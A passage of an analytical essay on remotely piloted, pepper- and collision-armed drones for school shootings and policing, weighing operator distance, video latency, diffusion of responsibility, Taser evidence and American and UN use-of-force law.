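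The alarm goes to a control room in Austin, about 1,000 miles from Deltona. Staff there can investigate it and alert emergency services while they launch the drones, according to The Texas Tribune's *Photos*, a report on the company's January 2026 exercises. The drones leave their boxes in groups of three, and the company aims to have them in the air within five seconds.

The pilots then search for the attacker using video from the drones and a detailed 3D model of the school. The drones fly at 30 to 50 miles per hour indoors, and their batteries last 10 to 15 minutes. They cannot open doors, though they can break some windows. At 30 miles per hour a drone covers about 130 metres in ten seconds, so it could probably fly from its box to a known location nearby within the company's 15 seconds. Finding the attacker is harder. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that several teachers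 often press their buttons at once and that attackers can move very quickly. By the time the staff work out where an attacker was, he may be in another part of the building.

Once a pilot finds the suspect, the drone sounds a siren and a voice orders the person to drop the gun, lie down and surrender, as Marston described in Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025). The drone can also flash a strobe light. A siren loud enough to distract an attacker may make the order hard to hear. Deltona has armed staff and a police deputy, who could be in the corridor holding guns. A pilot would have to recognise them quickly, and they might not obey an order to lie down while a shooter was nearby.

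If the person does not surrender, the pilot uses pepper gel or pepper balls to make it hard for them to see. In a closed corridor, the pepper may affect everyone nearby. As a last step, the pilot flies the drone into the person at 50 or 60 miles per hour, which Marston compared to a blow from a baseball bat. Each drone weighs four to six pounds, according to the Washington Times, and even a four-pound drone at 50 miles per hour has roughly four times the energy of a baseball thrown at 90. The company calls its drones non-lethal, but "less lethal" is the safer term for a device that can hit a teenager that hard.

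Police can watch the live video and the 3D model on an app as they approach. Trevor Autrey, the deputy at Deltona, expects the drones to show him where the attacker is and to distract the attacker if Autrey has to fight. This could be the system's most useful contribution, and it does not require a weapon. But in Uvalde, police were already in the building and waited outside the classroom, so better video might not have helped.

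The company's response times are also unproven, because no one has yet used the drones against a real shooter. Marston told The Washington Times that the goal was to respond in five seconds, confront the attacker in 15 and "degrade or incapacitate" them in 50. Von Quednow reported a claim of 60 seconds for the last step. In October 2026, *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) still described the 15-second figure as an aim. These times start with the alarm, so they leave out the time it takes someone to realise what is happening and press a button.

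### Who decides to use force

*See The Drones States Are Testing to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) describes the pilots as employees of Campus Guardian Angel who fly from its Austin headquarters. Some are champion drone racers, and some are as young as 18, according to TechSpot. The company also employs former police tactical officers and experienced emergency dispatchers, and it trains its pilots with former special forces soldiers. Racing is good preparation for flying down a corridor at 50 miles per hour, but it doesn't teach a pilot to tell whether the person at the far end is the attacker.

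Published accounts conflict on who can decide to fire. In November 2025 The Washington Times reported that only a sworn school district officer could authorise force against a shooter. In April 2026 DroneXL reported that the pilots reserve the right to act on their own during an attack, although Marston said the company defers to police in most cases. The company may have changed its rules between the two reports, it may have different rules for different schools, or one of the reports may be wrong.

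The first rule would be hard to follow within 15 seconds. An officer would have to learn of the attack, look at the video and give permission, possibly while running towards the gunfire. Georgia also plans to test the drones in some schools that have no officer on campus, where someone elsewhere would have to give permission. The second rule allows a much faster response, but it lets a private employee in another state decide to use force on a person in a school.

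It is also unclear whether police can stop a pilot. Officers can see the video and talk to the control room, but the main public accounts do not describe any way for an officer to halt a drone or lock its weapon, or what happens if an officer says stop and the pilot disagrees. The sheriff's announcement does not mention who authorises force. The Florida contract might settle these questions, but it does not appear to be publicly available.

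Florida law allows trained school guardians to act as law enforcement only as far as necessary to prevent or stop an active attack, and it makes county sheriffs responsible for a training programme. These provisions do not obviously cover a drone pilot in Texas. Federal aviation rules may not cover the pilot either. According to DroneXL, they govern outdoor airspace, so the pilots work to the company's own training standards. A guard in a Florida school may therefore have to meet clearer public requirements than a pilot who can knock a student down from 1,000 miles away.

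### An experiment in virtual reality

The best available experiment on using robots to intervene in a school shooting tested autonomous ground robots, not Mithril's drones. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg and Wagner (2025) asked men at a university to play a school shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School in Colorado, the site of a 1999 massacre. Each man had five minutes to shoot as many computer-controlled students and teachers as he could. In most groups, two robots, one on each floor, tried to get in his way.

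The analysis covered 150 men with an average age of 23.5, in five groups of 30. Another 22 people did not finish, mostly because they felt unwell or distressed. The robots either followed the shooter at a distance of five metres or raced to where software predicted he would be in five seconds. Some distracted him only by their presence, while others also used lights and a siren, with or without smoke.

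| Condition | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 |
| Robot approaches closely, no other distraction | 32.1 |
| Robot approaches closely with lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Robot keeps its distance, with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Robot approaches closely with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The most aggressive robot reduced the number of victims by 46.6 per cent compared with no robot, a large effect that chance is unlikely to explain. When McClurg and Wagner combined all the robot groups, the average was 26.2 victims. The difference between this average and that of the group without a robot was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing many hypotheses (p = 0.057, above the usual limit of 0.05). The paper also describes the group without a robot as coming from an earlier study. If so, the comparison is weaker than it would be if the men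 had been randomly assigned to the groups.

Most of the benefit came from smoke. Adding lights and a siren to an approaching robot reduced the number of victims by only 8.9 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. Adding smoke reduced it by a further 35.6 per cent. The lights and siren seemed to draw more of the men's attention to the robot, but the men kept shooting people. Campus Guardian Angel's drones have strobes and sirens but no smoke. Pepper gel might block an attacker's view in a similar way, and a collision might do more than smoke, but the experiment tested neither.

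The men also knew that nothing could hurt them and that they would go home in an hour or so. McClurg and Wagner cite earlier work in which men playing shooters fired about as often and as accurately as real attackers and hit similar numbers of people. That supports using the simulation to model shooting, but not to model how a real attacker would react to a robot. The simulated robots always had the shooter's location, with no faulty sensors or delays, and no student could be mistaken for the shooter. The experiment did not measure whether smoke would slow students trying to escape. It gives a reason to study robots that block an attacker's view, but it cannot show how many lives Mithril's drones would save.

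### Objections and replies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued in 2026 that antagonising an active shooter with a small drone is dangerous. Its most specific concern is that the shooter will fire at the drone and hit people running away behind it. Mithril does not appear to have answered EFF directly, but Christian Van Sloun, its chief drone pilot, has said the company does not care if its drones get shot because they are "metal and plastic". Marston has also cited Ukrainian soldiers who told him they had lost only one drone to gunfire in 600 missions. Both statements address whether the drone survives, but in a school corridor a shot that misses the drone may be more dangerous than one that hits it.

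EFF also expects drones to injure bystanders or people trying to help. Marston acknowledged that bystanders could be hurt, and The Washington Times reported that the company has insurance of up to $5 million for each injury to a bystander from a pepper round or stun grenade. The company argues that its drones are still safer than an officer firing live rounds. That is true of a single shot, and it is a good argument if a pilot uses pepper gel where an officer would otherwise have fired, but it is less convincing if pilots use drones where nobody would have fired a gun. EFF made a related point about Axon in 2022, when it warned that police would use a Taser more readily if it felt like a video game.

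The limits on when pilots may use the drones are already uncertain. TechSpot reported that the company says they are only for active shooters. But Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that pilots could step in if a student pulled a knife, though they would not break up a schoolyard fight. A pilot in Texas would have to decide whether a student with a knife was about to kill someone or was frightened and backing away. The company has also demonstrated its drones to oil and gas producers, financial firms and retailers, so EFF's worry that school drones will make armed drones seem normal elsewhere is reasonable, even if none of those businesses has bought them.

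Marston compares the drones to fire sprinklers, as Smith did when he announced the Taser drone. Sprinklers show that safety equipment can be worth having even if it sits unused for years. But a sprinkler does not have to distinguish an attacker from a fleeing student, and engineers can test it with real fires.

EFF also objects that the system is unproven, since online demonstrations show drones hitting stationary mannequins. The company has run more realistic exercises, including one with police and actors in an empty Texas high school. Marston says work with the FBI and others has gone well. He told Von Quednow that he wants a broader study in a peer-reviewed journal, and the company has applied for grants to pay for one.

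Florida's evaluation will probably not settle the matter. The state plans to count violent incidents, measure response times and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. Blad counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths nationwide in 2026 by late May, so three Florida schools will most likely have none during the trial. False alarms and drills are far more likely and could show how often a pilot picks the wrong person, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's account of the evaluation mentions neither.

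## How does distance change an operator's judgment?

A pilot in Austin deciding whether to fly a drone into a student in Florida knows only what comes over the screen and headset. As a result, the pilot may misunderstand what is happening, and may also be more or less willing to hurt someone than an officer in the corridor would be. Researchers have measured how distance affects understanding in some detail, though mostly with unarmed robots. The evidence on willingness to hurt someone is indirect and partly contradictory, and nobody appears to have tested this experimentally with an armed police robot.

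### What a camera leaves out

*Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026) defines situation awareness in remote operation as noticing what matters, understanding it and anticipating what may happen after the next command. An operator can notice what matters without understanding it well. For example, deputies in Sacramento could see the man in the garage and the knife in his hand but could not tell whether he was waiting for them.

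An officer in a doorway judges distance with two eyes and can lean round the door, while a robot's operator usually sees a flat picture from one or a few cameras. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), which tested remotely driven vehicles, lists the common faults of such video. The picture has no depth, so operators misjudge the distance to obstacles. Cameras work poorly in darkness and sun glare, the image is distorted towards the edges, and pictures from several cameras do not always line up. A police operator using such video might think a man with a knife is within reach of a hostage when he is across the room.

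Officers at the scene misjudge distance too. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior*, officers facing a suspect with a knife consistently underestimated how far away he was. A camera view should therefore be compared with what a frightened person sees at the scene rather than with perfect sight, but nobody seems to have made that comparison directly for police work.

A narrow view causes a different kind of mistake, in which operators lose track of whatever leaves the picture. For police, that may be a second person. In *SPOT* (2026), an experiment with a remotely operated humanoid robot, operators who saw through an ordinary onboard camera lost track of objects this way and needed extra time to find them again. An external camera kept the whole scene visible but made precise movements harder. Operators recovered lost objects fastest with a wide view through a headset.

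Two-lens cameras and depth sensors can restore some of the depth perception an operator loses by working remotely, and *A Multi-View 3D Telepresence System for XR Robot Teleoperation* (2026) cites evidence that they improve the handling of objects. A robot small enough to throw through a window probably has little room for them.

The most important part of the camera picture, such as the object in a suspect's hand, is often tiny. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, found that correct decisions to shoot or hold fire were associated with looking at the right place at the right time. In one of the studies, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect raised the share of their gaze on the object in his hand from 18 to 71 per cent. A robot's operator can do the same only if the camera is pointing at the hands and the picture is sharp enough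 to tell a gun from a phone. Zooming in on the hands hides the rest of the room, and an operator who is also steering may be looking at the door frame instead of the suspect's hands.

Video also leaves out much of what happened before the robot arrived. An operator whose robot enters a house in the second hour of a standoff may see a man shouting without knowing what someone said to him a minute earlier. A drone's rotors can drown out what he says. Without sound, a man shouting that he surrenders may look much like a man shouting threats.

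### The person has already moved

Suppose the latency between an event at the scene and the robot's response is 0.4 seconds. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 0.6 metres in that time, a little less than a step. Someone running at 5 metres a second moves 2 metres, enough to get round a corner or put another person in the line of fire.

A total of 0.4 seconds is optimistic, because people need time to react even without a robot. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a study of gaze training for police cadets, cites an experiment in which suspects took an average of 0.36 seconds to raise a gun from the ground, aim and fire. Officers who were already aiming at the suspect took 0.38 seconds to fire back. If the equipment adds 0.4 seconds to that reaction time, the total latency is 0.78 seconds. In that time, the walker moves about 1.2 metres and the runner 3.9.

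The officer in that experiment reacted too slowly to save himself, but an operator who reacts too slowly usually loses only a robot. The operator therefore has much less reason to fire early, unless the suspect is threatening somebody else. The delay is more dangerous when the suspect is surrendering, because he can drop his gun in the time it takes the operator to see him holding it and send the command to fire.

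The machine may also be moving. A school drone flying at 50 miles per hour covers almost nine metres in 0.4 seconds, so a pilot who sees a child step out of a classroom may not be able to turn it in time.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, measured how delay affects steering. Ten people used a joystick to drive a simulated robot along a route as quickly and accurately as they could, while software delayed their commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds. As the delay grew, they drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. Both effects first became significant between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Their brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in a way that usually accompanies a higher mental workload. Operators may therefore be struggling at delays too short to visibly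 affect their driving.

The paper suggests 400 milliseconds as the maximum acceptable delay, partly because participants' brain signals stopped changing noticeably beyond that delay. This is a weak basis for a limit, because a small further change would be easy to miss with only ten participants, and their driving was already significantly worse at 300 milliseconds. The experiment also delayed only the commands, while a real robot's video arrives late as well.

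Longer delays do not always ruin a task. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), operators steering a robot designed to work inside blood vessels reached the target in 53 of 54 attempts. In the worst conditions, a command typically took 392 milliseconds to arrive and a video image took 522, a total of almost a second. The only failure happened under those conditions, and the researchers attributed it to a fault in the robot.

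The difference is probably that the target stayed still. Chen's participants dealt with delay by slowing down, and an operator inching a robot towards a locked door can do the same. But when police use force, the other person often sets the pace. The operators in Lubbock who drove a robot onto a fleeing man could not slow down without letting him get away.

### The lighter in Chula Vista

Distance also gives police more time to look before anyone has to act. The Chula Vista Police Department (2024) reports that it had flown more than 20,000 drone missions by July 2024. The drone arrived before patrol officers 14,830 times, and 4,336 times officers did not need to go at all. When the drone arrived first, it took 93 seconds on average. That is much faster than the department's 3.9-minute average for life-threatening calls, possibly because the two times are measured from different starting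 points.

The operator can hear the emergency call as it comes in and launch a drone before a dispatcher has sent anyone. In October 2023, callers gave the wrong location for a burning car, and the operator found the car on video. Officers pulled the driver out seconds before fire engulfed it.

The department's best-known case is from 2019, when callers reported a man waving a gun outside a taco shop. Roxana Kennedy, the police chief, told Governing that an operator at headquarters, more than half a mile away, saw the man sitting on a bench, apparently talking to himself and holding what looked like a small handgun. When he raised it to his mouth, the operator thought he was about to kill himself, but the gun was a lighter and he was lighting a cigarette. The officers responding to the report walked up to him calmly and arrested him.

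In Kennedy's account, the operator recognised the lighter and told the officers. Western City reported that the officers recognised it themselves while watching the live video. Both may be true, and having several observers was part of the benefit.

For much of the flight, however, the video had seemed to confirm the callers' mistaken belief that the man had a gun. The operator learned it was a lighter because the drone stayed long enough for the man to use it, and because nobody had to act in the meantime. If the drone had carried a Taser, the moment he raised the "gun" to his mouth might have looked like the last chance to save his life.

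Police in Everett, Washington, had an almost identical case in January 2026. Someone reported a man pointing a gun at people in the street, but a drone arrived just before the officers and its operator saw that the object was a lighter, according to My Everett News' *Everett Police Share Drone Footage of Man Threatening People* (2026). The operator passed this on before officers approached the man, according to KIRO 7's *Everett police drone helps de-escalate report of man pointing gun-like object*.

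These cases are good evidence that an unarmed drone can prevent a shooting. They don't show how often operators judge a situation correctly, because police departments choose which videos to publish. Chula Vista's summary of its 20,000 missions counts arrests and cancelled patrols, but not the times an operator mistook a harmless object for a weapon.

### Several people watching one picture

More observers help only if they understand the picture in the same way. For *Seeing as One?*, Lundgaard (2025) spent 390 hours in the field with Norwegian police as they introduced drones. Eighteen officers trained as pilots for the one-year trial, and their superiors expected shared video to give everyone the same understanding and reduce the need for radio calls.

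Drone footage sometimes corrected a mistaken report. A caller once said that two groups of young people were about to fight, and the drone showed them filming each other rapping and dancing. But at a protest, a commander who was new to drones had to ask the pilots what their pictures showed. He also asked them to search places that are hard to see from above. Lundgaard saw similar confusion in several operations, especially where the local police had little experience with drones. The police eventually wrote a 70-page manual on how to describe what a drone sees.

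An armed robot would make this problem more serious. A chief who approves force while watching the operator's video may be less used to such pictures and may accept the operator's explanation, even though the chief may appear to be checking the operator's judgment. Two people would then have agreed to use force based on one person's interpretation of the scene. Asking the chief to describe the picture before hearing the operator's view would be a better check, though it takes time.

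In earlier work in control rooms, Lundgaard also found that staff rarely question reports from officers at the scene, because only the officers can see it. If staff trust drone video as much, a mistake in the first description may be hard to correct.

### Does safety make officers more careful?

Supporters of armed robots argue that officers make worse decisions when they are afraid. As Isaacs and colleagues describe the argument, an officer who cannot be hurt can hold fire in an ambiguous situation and wait for a negotiator. The officer may also be able to use a Taser on an armed person, which is often too dangerous by hand because Tasers have a short range.

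The claim about fear has good experimental support. Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012), in *Shoot or don't shoot?*, showed 36 police officers life-size videos of suspects who either drew a gun and fired or surrendered with empty hands. In half of the trials, a cannon shot small plastic pellets at the officers' legs when a suspect fired. Officers shot surrendering suspects about 18 per cent of the time with the cannon on and about 12 per cent with it off, according to *The Anxiety Bias*, Tactical Science's summary of the experiment.

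Fear made the officers rely more on what they expected to see, but it did not seem to change where they looked. Their mistaken shots came about 100 milliseconds faster than their correct ones, so they had probably fired before they could see whether there was a gun.

*Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* (Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues, 2019) found much the same in 54 police recruits. The recruits had to press a button if a man on a screen drew a gun and do nothing if he drew a phone. When a wrong or slow answer could bring an electric shock, they responded to the gun faster and more accurately, but they also pressed the button more often when he drew a phone. A smaller group of 22 civilians showed no significant increase in those mistakes.

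Fear affects arrests as well as shooting. In *Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers’ actions*, Renden, Landman and colleagues (2017) found that the more anxious officers communicated worse and used less proportionate force during arrests.

These experiments support moving officers out of danger, but in none of them did officers operate a robot. When Nieuwenhuys and colleagues switched off the cannon, the officers still saw a life-size suspect five metres away, without delay and with a clear view of his hands. A robot removes the danger but also worsens the officer's view. Safety alone does not prevent mistaken shootings either, since officers still shot roughly one surrendering suspect in eight when they had nothing to fear.

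An operator may also be afraid for other people. In Dallas, the chief was mainly concerned for the officers he would otherwise have had to send down the hallway. A pilot in Austin who confronts a school shooter remotely is safe, but thinks a child may die if the drone is a second late. The experiments with pellets and shocks tested fear for oneself, and it is not clear that fear for others impairs judgment any less.

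### Does a screen make force easier?

Opponents expect the same distance to weaken restraint. They worry about dehumanisation (seeing another person as less than fully human) and moral distance (the feeling that what happens at the other end has little to do with you). Axon's former ethics board gave a similar warning when it opposed the Taser drone.

In the most direct experiment, Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist in California, and his colleagues asked 317 students to test a fake machine that supposedly ground up ladybirds. Each student was given ten ladybirds in capsules and told to kill at least two. Students sitting two feet from the machine chose to kill fewer than students who operated it over a video link, according to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*. CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) adds that those who killed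 more reported fewer negative feelings.

Among the students using video, it made little difference whether they thought the machine was nearby or on the other side of the country. If the same is true of police, an operator in a van outside the house may be as detached as one in another state. But this is weak evidence about decisions involving people. The students had permission to kill, faced no danger and did not have to explain themselves to an investigator. Many people who would kill an insect over video would also not hurt a person that way.

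An experiment in which participants spoke to another person had a weaker result. In *Making Decisions From a Distance*, Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish (2015) had participants advise a young woman, who was working with the researchers, on medical treatment, either face to face or by video. The choices included a painful treatment that worked better than a painless one. Only participants who defined themselves mainly through their relationships with others recommended riskier and more painful treatments over video than face to face. Lee and colleagues suggest that such people rely more on the social cues that video weakens. A police force could not safely assume from this that video affects all operators or none of them.

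Picture quality may also matter. Nautilus' *How We're Becoming Bigger Jerks Online* reports experiments in which people divided money less generously when their partner's face was blurred, including during a video call. Thermal cameras and poor indoor video also hide faces. Dividing money is very different from firing a weapon, but the finding is one reason to want a clear view of a person's face as well as their hands.

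Military drone crews are the closest real comparison. Two pilots' accounts disagree, and they are too few to settle how distance affects judgment. One pilot, whom Isaacs and colleagues quote, described the job as "like a video game" and said it could get "a little bloodthirsty". The other, in Mind Matters' *Will killer drones make killing easier?* (2018), disliked the phrase "PlayStation mentality" and said flying a drone felt very much like flying a fast jet.

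*'Drones for good'* (van der Maarel, 2025) summarises research on military crews as finding that operators face less physical risk but more moral and psychological harm, because they see detailed images of what happens. This is a reason to doubt that screens simply numb people, since someone who felt nothing would not suffer that harm. But feeling terrible afterwards does not prove that an operator was careful beforehand, and the finding may apply less to police operators, who may watch someone for only a few minutes.

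van der Maarel also studied the Dutch national police drone team. Its officers felt far from what they regarded as "real" operations, and emotionally further from the purpose of their job, which was to serve and protect. They nevertheless remained strongly committed to police values and thought of their drones as a force for good. The study is useful because it followed real police officers, but it describes how they felt about their work rather than whether they would use force more readily. A belief that the drone is doing good could restrain an operator or make it easier to justify using it.

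### Who feels responsible?

Diffusion of responsibility happens when several people share a decision and each feels less answerable for the result. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, tested this with real, mildly painful electric shocks. Volunteers earned a little money each time they ordered a shock to another volunteer's hand. Either a person or a simple button-pressing machine carried out the order. In a third condition, the experimenter decided and the volunteer only passed the order on to another person.

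The table shows the volunteers' behaviour in the second of two experiments, which had 48 participants, and how responsible they felt in both.

| Volunteer's role | Average shocks ordered in 60 rounds | Felt responsibility, first experiment | Felt responsibility, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides, and a robot carries it out | 22.6 | 82% | 86% |
| Decides, and a person carries it out | 22.5 | 81% | 76% |
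| Passes on the experimenter's order | 27.5 | 56% | 56% |

Using a robot did not lead people to order more shocks, and in the second experiment they felt more responsible with a robot than with a person, perhaps because there was nobody else to share the blame. They felt much less responsible when they were passing on someone else's decision. In that condition, the experimenter ordered 30 shocks and most people complied, although ten of the 48 refused at least some of the orders to hurt someone. Among the volunteers who were free to choose, those who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks.

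For police robots, this suggests that the chain of command is a bigger risk than the machine. An operator who triggers a weapon because a chief has approved it is much like the volunteers who passed on an order. The chief may not feel fully responsible either. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) found that both people who gave orders and people who obeyed them had a weaker sense of having caused what happened.

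The volunteers in the robot experiment always watched the victim's hand on video, even when a person gave the shock. The experiment therefore compared a robot with a human helper, and cannot show what would have happened if the volunteers had been in the same room as the victim. The volunteers also knew that the experiment allowed the shocks, whereas police work under laws and may lose their jobs for a bad decision.

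Isaacs and colleagues point out that sharing a decision can also help, because calmer judgment may prevail when several officers decide together in a calm room. That seems most likely if each of them can stop the weapon. If the operator needs only one superior's approval, involving more people may mainly lead each of them to rely on the others.

### What police did with Tasers

Tasers provide a test outside the laboratory, because their supporters also expected them to replace guns. The research organisation AIR (2025) reports that American police killed more than 1,200 people in 2024, 97 per cent of them with firearms. A weapon that replaced even a small share of those shootings would save many lives.

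In March 2010, Chicago extended Tasers from sergeants and field training officers to ordinary patrol officers. Ba and Grogger (2018), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, used the change to estimate how officers used the new weapon. Taser use rose sharply, and at first it replaced little other force. After retraining, officers substituted Tasers for other force more often, but for milder force as well as more serious force. Fewer officers got hurt, while the number of injured civilians did not change.

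Ba and Grogger found no evidence that officers fired their guns less after Tasers were introduced, and they reached the same conclusion in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019). Shootings are rarer than other uses of force, so a small reduction would be hard to detect, though a large one should have been visible.

Other evidence is more favourable. The National Institute of Justice's *Less Lethal Technology* describes a comparison of seven American police agencies that used electroshock weapons with six that did not. It attributes a 70 per cent fall in officer injuries and a 40 per cent fall in suspect injuries to the weapons. In the agencies that adopted them, the share of officers needing medical attention after using force fell from 13 to 8 per cent, and the share of suspects needing it fell from 55 to 40 per cent. These raw falls are smaller than the 70 and 40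 per cent figures, which presumably also account for what happened in the other six agencies.

*Technological Innovation and Police Officers’ Understanding and Use of Force*, based on observation and interviews in three American city police departments, found that officers sometimes used a Taser when they thought they would otherwise have had to shoot, but also used it to threaten people into obeying. These threats left no physical evidence, and statistics that count only shots would miss them. An operator who hovered a Taser-armed drone in front of someone's face would be making the same kind of threat, and could do it many times a day.

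Chicago's experience may not fully apply to robots. A patrol officer carries both a Taser and a gun, and may choose the gun because an armed person is too close or too dangerous for a Taser. An operator who can safely bring a Taser within range might have a better chance of using it instead of a gun. Most ground robots also have to come from a specialist unit, which makes casual use less likely, but a drone already on a roof or in a school corridor is readily available, much like a patrol officer's Taser.

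The results in Chicago are still a good reason not to count every use of a robot's weapon as a shooting avoided. Police would need to compare similar incidents with and without the robot, and include all uses of force, not only deaths.

### From the police cordon to another state

Operator presence involves more than distance from the robot, and distance may not even be the main cause of delay. A weak radio signal inside a concrete building could cause more delay than a good line across several states. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the 1,000 miles between Austin and Deltona add only about eight milliseconds each way. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots*, the typical delay over a real remote connection was 9 milliseconds for commands and 17 for video, far less than on the worst simulated network.

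Distance has a larger effect on what the operator can learn and do without the robot. An operator at the police cordon can hear a shot or a shout directly, ask a relative which room the man is in, and talk to the negotiator between calls. If the video freezes, an officer at a window may still be able to see. The operator may also be close enough to be in danger, and so lose some of the calm that comes with safety. The ladybird experiment gives no reason to expect that operators will be more restrained if they watch the screen from near the house. The stronger reason to put the operator at the cordon is better information and more people who can point out a mistake.

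An operator in a control room across town is safer than officers at the cordon and has some information they lack. Chula Vista's operator can hear the caller's voice, watch from above and tell officers to keep their distance. Officers can correct the operator once they arrive, but until then the operator has only the emergency call and the video. An armed drone would be quickest to use in those first minutes, when nobody on the ground could tell the operator that the man on the bench was holding a lighter.

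A pilot in another state depends almost entirely on what others have prepared. Campus Guardian Angel's 3D model of a school does not show which teacher is carrying a gun that day or which student always wears a long coat. But a central team can practise full-time and learn from incidents at many schools, so its pilots could become much better at reading drone video than a local deputy who flies twice a year.

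Distance also affects what happens after a mistake. An operator at the cordon can send in the medics waiting nearby and may be able to go in personally. In *On having very long arms*, Nagel and Waldmann found that people think a person has a stronger duty to help when their means of helping are close to the victim, even if they are far away themselves. By that standard, the public may expect a lot from a pilot whose drone is hovering over an injured student. The pilot can call an ambulance and speak to the student through the drone, but needs someone at the scene to stop the bleeding.

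## When is force by robot justified if no officer is in danger?

Officers who shoot someone usually say they feared for their own life or someone else's. A robot's operator can normally give only the second reason. How much that matters depends on three legal tests: necessity, imminence and proportionality. Force is necessary if police could not have achieved a lawful aim with less force or none. A threat is imminent if it is immediate, and force is proportionate if the harm it does fits the threat. American courts combine all three into one broad test of reasonableness, while United Nations standards state them separately and are stricter about when police may kill.

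### The American test

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, and a police shooting counts as a seizure of the person shot. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court considered the shooting of a burglar who was running away at night. He was young, slight and unarmed, and the Court found that the officer could not reasonably have thought he posed any threat. Since then, police have been allowed to use deadly force against someone escaping only if they have good reason to believe that the person threatens to kill or seriously injure them or somebody else. *Use of Force* (1991), a guide to leading American cases, notes that they must also give a warning when feasible.

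An operator can satisfy the *Garner* rule without being in danger, because a threat to other people is enough. But the operator may find it harder to show that only force could have stopped an escape. An officer on foot may lose a suspect who gets round a corner, while a drone can often follow him until officers catch up.

In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that every claim that police used excessive force, deadly or not, during an arrest or stop must be judged by "objective reasonableness", so the injured person does not have to prove malice. Police Magazine quotes the three factors a court considers: how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to "the officers or others", and whether he was resisting or running away. The court must take the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and allow for the "split-second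 judgments" that police often make in tense and fast-changing circumstances.

This test is generous to police. FLETC's *Part II*, a lesson from the training centres for US federal officers, explains that an officer's choice need only fall within the range of reasonableness, even if another option looks better in hindsight.

*Barnes v. Felix* concerned how far back a court should look when judging an officer's use of force. In April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over suspected toll violations. When Barnes began to drive off, Felix jumped onto the doorsill. Two seconds later he began shooting into the car without being able to see inside. He fired twice and killed Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds. They ruled for Felix because an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life.

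The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). A court must consider all the relevant circumstances, including earlier events, which may make an ambiguous movement look more or less threatening. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the shooting was reasonable.

When police use a robot, the events before it fires may cover several hours. A court could consider why police sent in an armed machine, what negotiators had already learned, and whether anyone had thought of a less dangerous payload. After *Barnes*, police cannot defend the use of a robot's weapon by pointing only to the last moment before it fired. But the Court left open whether creating the danger themselves counts against officers, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto the car. Police who drive a robot into a frightened man's bedroom could face the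 same question.

### An officer who is not on the scene

The phrase "on the scene" does not fit a remote operator well. *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing* (Enemark, 2021) describes a strict reading of *Graham* under which an officer who uses force remotely cannot claim to have acted reasonably. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, took nearly the opposite view after Dallas, arguing that the choice of weapon generally makes no legal difference, whether police use a robot, a gun or a fist. It made an exception for weapons that cause suffering that "shocks the conscience" or are so unreliable that they are likely to hurt bystanders.

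The ACLU's reading is more plausible because the Court contrasted the officer on the scene with a judge using hindsight, not with an officer further away. Police snipers also shoot from a distance. Still, an operator's use of force should not be justified by things that only someone in the room could have noticed.

It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. A court considers the facts known to the officer at the time, but several people may be involved in using a robot, and each may know something different. A negotiator may have just heard a man agree to come out, while the operator sees only that he has picked up his rifle. If a court considered only what the operator knew, police could make force look more reasonable by telling the operator less.

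The allowance for split-second judgments is harder to apply. The passage that FLETC quotes from *Graham* refers to a lack of time and certainty and does not mention officers' lives, although *Use of Force* describes the allowance as a "break" for officers in situations that involve their own lives. An operator may have little time or certainty when a gunman is shooting at children, but may have hours when the gunman is alone in a locked house. An operator who is out of danger does not automatically lose the allowance, but would have to show why the decision could not wait.

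In *Barnes*, four of the nine justices added an opinion about how dangerous traffic stops are. They wrote that an officer has no good options when a driver pulls away, because letting the driver go, chasing him, shooting at the tyres and jumping onto the car could all get someone killed. They counted the danger to other drivers and pedestrians as well as to the officer, so their reasoning would still partly apply if only a robot were next to the car. But the robot's operator often has another option, which is to keep watching.

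### Warning, last resort and medical aid

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) are more specific than the American test. A UN crime congress in Havana adopted them as guidance for governments, not as a treaty. A victim in Dallas could not simply sue under them, but they set out fairly exactly what an operator and a commander would have to do.

Police must try non-violent means first, as far as possible. They may use force only if other means are "ineffective or without any promise of achieving the intended result". The ACLU thinks American law also treats lethal force as a last resort, but that is stricter than FLETC's range of reasonable choices. For a police robot, non-violent means include everything it can do without a weapon, such as carrying in a telephone or watching the door while officers wait. A commander who compares the robot's weapon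 only with an armed assault by officers has not met the duty to try non-violent means first.

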